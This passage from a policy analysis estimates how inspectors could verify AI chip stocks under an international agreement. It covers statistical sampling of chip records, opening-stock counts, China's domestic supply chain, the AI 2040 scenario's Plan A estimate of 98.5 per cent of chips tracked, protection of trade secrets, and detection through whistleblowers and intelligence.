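$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The table applies this to an illustrative list of 2 million chips, each worth one H100e.

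| Share of false records | Chips affected | Records to check |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200,000 | 29 |
| 5% | 100,000 | 59 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 2,995 |

The number of records inspectors need to check depends little on the length of the list. If 1 per cent of records are false, inspectors need 299 random draws from a list of 2 million to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, and 258 from a list of 1,000.

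The 145,000 H100e that could support one very large training run would be 7.25 per cent of this list, and 40 checks would be enough to detect a discrepancy of that size. An outside analyst would need to estimate the whole stock with a standard deviation of at most 2.2 per cent to detect the same discrepancy.

Asking a state to produce chips sampled from a list can expose hidden chips only if the list includes them. The state's own declaration leaves out undeclared chips, so inspectors should instead draw serial numbers from a supplier's shipping records and ask the state to produce those chips. They can also pick chips in a server hall and look for them in the declaration, but this covers only the halls they are allowed to enter.

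The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every false record they check. If forged labels fooled them half the time, they would need 598 checks instead of 299 to have the same chance of catching a false record when 1 per cent of records are false. The state must also hand over its full declaration before inspectors draw the sample, or it could correct the sampled entries.

A mismatch may be an honest mistake. If 0.5 per cent of an honest company's records contain clerical errors, inspectors who make 299 checks will find at least one error 78 per cent of the time. They therefore have to investigate each mismatch, or check enough records to tell an ordinary error rate from a suspicious one. Distinguishing a rate of 1.5 per cent from one of 0.5 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of mistaking either for the other, takes about 1,000 checks.

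### Chips from before the agreement

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose locating every chip once, either through declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories that make new chips, and then keeping it under observation. Security cameras in a data centre could show whether declared chips leave the building. These inspections could start immediately if governments gave access.

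A chip might also report its location by answering signals from servers in known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond would put the chip within 150 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Scher and Thiergart think current chips probably need better protection against tampering. Inspectors would also have to trust the factory that built the protection. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) finds that no single technique gives enough assurance that a factory made a chip as designed.

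Older chips are a much harder problem, because the opening balance carries over the outside analyst's error. The next calculation again uses the imaginary country with a stock of 1.7 million H100e. It assumes that records cut the standard deviation to 3,000 H100e for production, 10,000 for imports, 1,000 for exports and 2,500 for retirements.

| Evidence | Standard deviation (H100e) | Smallest detectable shortfall (H100e) |
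|---|---|---|
| Open sources only | 204,000 | 671,000 |
| Good records of the year's flows | 150,000 | 495,000 |
| Good records, and an opening stock known to within 20,000 | 23,000 | 75,000 |

Nearly perfect records of one year's flows reduce the smallest detectable shortfall by only about a quarter. A better opening count does far more.

Old sales ledgers can help with that count but are least useful for smuggled chips. In the illustrative estimate for China, exact figures for legal imports and domestic production would lower the smallest detectable shortfall only from 1.48 million to 1.41 million H100e.

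Inspectors could estimate how many chips were smuggled into China by asking owners in other countries to show the chips they bought from Nvidia. Any missing chips might have been smuggled, but owners might also have lost track of them, perhaps because they scrapped servers without recording it. If China holds about a tenth of the world's 31 million H100e, other countries hold about 28 million. Losing track of just 1 per cent of those would leave 280,000 H100e unaccounted for, over two-fifths of the central estimate for smuggling into China. This method would therefore give a precise count of China's chips only if owners elsewhere kept unusually good records.

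In a stock that grows 2.6-fold a year, chips from the last two years make up 85 per cent of the total. If governments kept serial-number records for two years before they signed an agreement, they would have a good opening count for most of the stock. Some tracking of buyers may already have begun. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 blog essay, the United States introduced rules in January that require chipmakers to verify the identities of their customers and their customers' customers, as part of a policy of selling certain chips to China. The essay doesn't specify whether the rules cover serial numbers.

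### The narrow supply chain and China's separate one

Proposals to track chips rely on the small number of companies that can make them. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is narrow and partly because developers are learning to train one model across many sites. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute depends on the same concentration, because inspectors could hardly enforce its limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unmonitored clusters if hundreds of companies made the chips.

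This argument weakens as China builds its own supply chain. According to Epoch AI, Huawei now supplies the country with more computing power, measured by rated speed, than Nvidia does, because official Nvidia exports paused. A new Huawei Ascend chip may contain dies from SMIC and memory from CXMT, and a third Chinese company may package it. Inspectors could still check each company's records against the others', but all of the companies answer to the government whose declaration the inspectors are testing.

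Scher and Thiergart argue that export controls make verification easier, because they concentrate chips in fewer countries and so reduce the number of governments that have to take part. But the controls also push China towards chips for which no foreign company holds records, which makes verification harder.

Foreign records could still set a useful upper limit on Huawei's output for the years up to 2025, because almost all the HBM in its chips came from abroad. SemiAnalysis estimates that China bought 13 million stacks. At the 910C's rate of about 0.1 H100e per stack and an 80 per cent packaging yield, these were enough for about 1.04 million H100e. ChinaTalk counted about 700,000 H100e from Huawei, so on these figures Huawei could have made at most 340,000 more, even if it received every stack. Memory makers' shipping records could replace the 13 million estimate with an actual count,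 although stacks smuggled later would raise the limit.

This check gets weaker as CXMT's output grows, and it doesn't apply to the Ascend 950PR, which uses no HBM. Where it fails, inspectors would have to work inside Chinese factories. They could count the wafers and packages entering and leaving a production line, which would replace the records a foreign partner would otherwise have provided. They couldn't observe earlier years' production, and a company could have rewritten its old logs before they arrived.

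An agreement would have to cover parts as well as finished chips to include dies in storage. Inspectors could then compare dies received with dies mounted and count the remainder. If a state had hidden some dies before the agreement, inspectors could still limit their use by tracking new high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which most designs need.

### Plan A's 98.5 per cent

*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, estimates how well the United States and China could track AI chips under Plan A, an agreement the group recommends but does not predict. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones and move them into data centres that the other side can audit.

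Astral Codex Ten explains the estimate that the two governments could track 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Most chips are in giant data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, so they are hard to hide, and the governments could trace the rest through customer records. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them, and both governments would send inspectors to check that every chip went to a licensed customer.

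It is less clear what the 98.5 per cent is a share of. Astral Codex Ten applies it to China's chips, but the AI Futures Project's supplement on covert projects estimates how much of the world's AI computing power China could divert if it began a year before the deal. Its 80 per cent interval is 0.1 to 1.4 per cent, assuming competent work on both sides and no unambiguous evidence reaching the United States. Before any allowance for later detection, the median is about 1.5 million H100e, or about 0.75 per cent of the roughly 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029 in the scenario.

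To show how much the difference matters, the table converts these shares into numbers of chips, using the illustrative assumption that China holds a tenth of the world total.

| Share of world computing power | With 31 million H100e (mid-2026) | With 200 million H100e (scenario, 2029) | Share of China's stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 31,000 | 200,000 | 1% |
| 0.75% | 230,000 | 1.5 million | 7.5% |
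| 1.4% | 430,000 | 2.8 million | 14% |

If the supplement's interval is right, then at its pessimistic end the United States could be confident of finding only about 86 per cent of China's chips. The 98.5 per cent figure would then be close to the pessimistic figure for the world, wrongly applied to one country. Even at the median, enough of today's chips would stay hidden for a training run of $8\times10^{26}$ operations in 100 days, on the assumptions used earlier for the 145,000 H100e.

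The median is still far better than open sources allow. An outside analyst could miss about 1.5 million H100e in a Chinese stock of 2 million, while the supplement's median is about 1.5 million in a stock of about 20 million. Serial numbers and supplier records could plausibly improve estimates by that much for recent chips. The estimate is more doubtful for smuggled and Chinese-made chips. The group's members also had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario.

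The AI Futures Project's main reply is that a hidden project would be too small to matter for a long time. In the branch of the scenario where China runs one, the project has about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25 per cent of the world total. This reply gets weaker as algorithms improve. Astral Codex Ten accepts that such a deal would become impossible once a dangerous AI could be trained on university-scale hardware. One commenter on the group's announcement expects that both governments could then run covert projects without the other knowing.

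### Trade secrets and foreign inspectors

Companies have good reasons to keep these records private. A foundry's yield data would help its competitors, and a sales ledger lists a company's customers and prices. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that verifying their proposed agreement could leak sensitive information and would impose costs on industry, but they consider the danger of an AI race worse.

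Inspectors don't need most of the sensitive details. They don't need prices once they have unit counts, and they can compare two companies' totals without seeing individual orders. A company could also encode each record as a digital fingerprint, a short string that reveals nothing about the record but would no longer match it if anyone altered the record. The company would hand over all the fingerprints at the start and later reveal only the records that inspectors drew. If inspectors drew 299 of 2 million records, the company would disclose about 0.015 per cent of them.

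*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that chips could be tracked without watching everyone. Under Plan A, factories, buyers and data centres would register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. The essay compares this with American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax, which burden manufacturers and pharmacies much more than the general public. Its guess is that chips would cost a few per cent more and that the industry would go from about averagely regulated to among the most heavily regulated.

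The comparison with pharmacy inspections is more persuasive for ordinary citizens than for states, which may fear that an inspector works for a rival power. Some AI chips presumably belong to military and intelligence agencies, which would be reluctant to admit foreign inspectors or reveal how many chips they have. If an agreement exempted these agencies' sites, a state could hide chips there without falsifying any commercial records.

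### Evidence from people

Records are only one way to find hidden chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. One uses security features inside chips, two use devices that monitor chips from outside, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. The paper makes the search for hidden data centres and scattered collections of chips one of the goals each layer has to meet, and does not treat counting chips as a separate layer.

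The paper also uses "compute accounting" in a different sense, to mean checking whether the declared uses of known chips add up to the work those chips could have done. This check can reveal a secret training run in a declared data centre, but it can't reveal chips that inspectors don't know exist.

The three layers that rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work) could start with little preparation, while those based on chips and monitoring devices still need substantial research. The three could also expose a stockpile that never appeared in any record. If each had an independent 40 per cent chance of exposing one, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 78 per cent.

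The detection methods probably aren't fully independent, because whistleblowing and interviews both depend on how many people know about the chips and how loyal they are. If those two methods always succeeded or failed together, the combined chance of detection would fall to 64 per cent. A state could improve its odds of hiding the chips by keeping the group small, but that gets harder as the stockpile grows, because more chips need more sites and staff.
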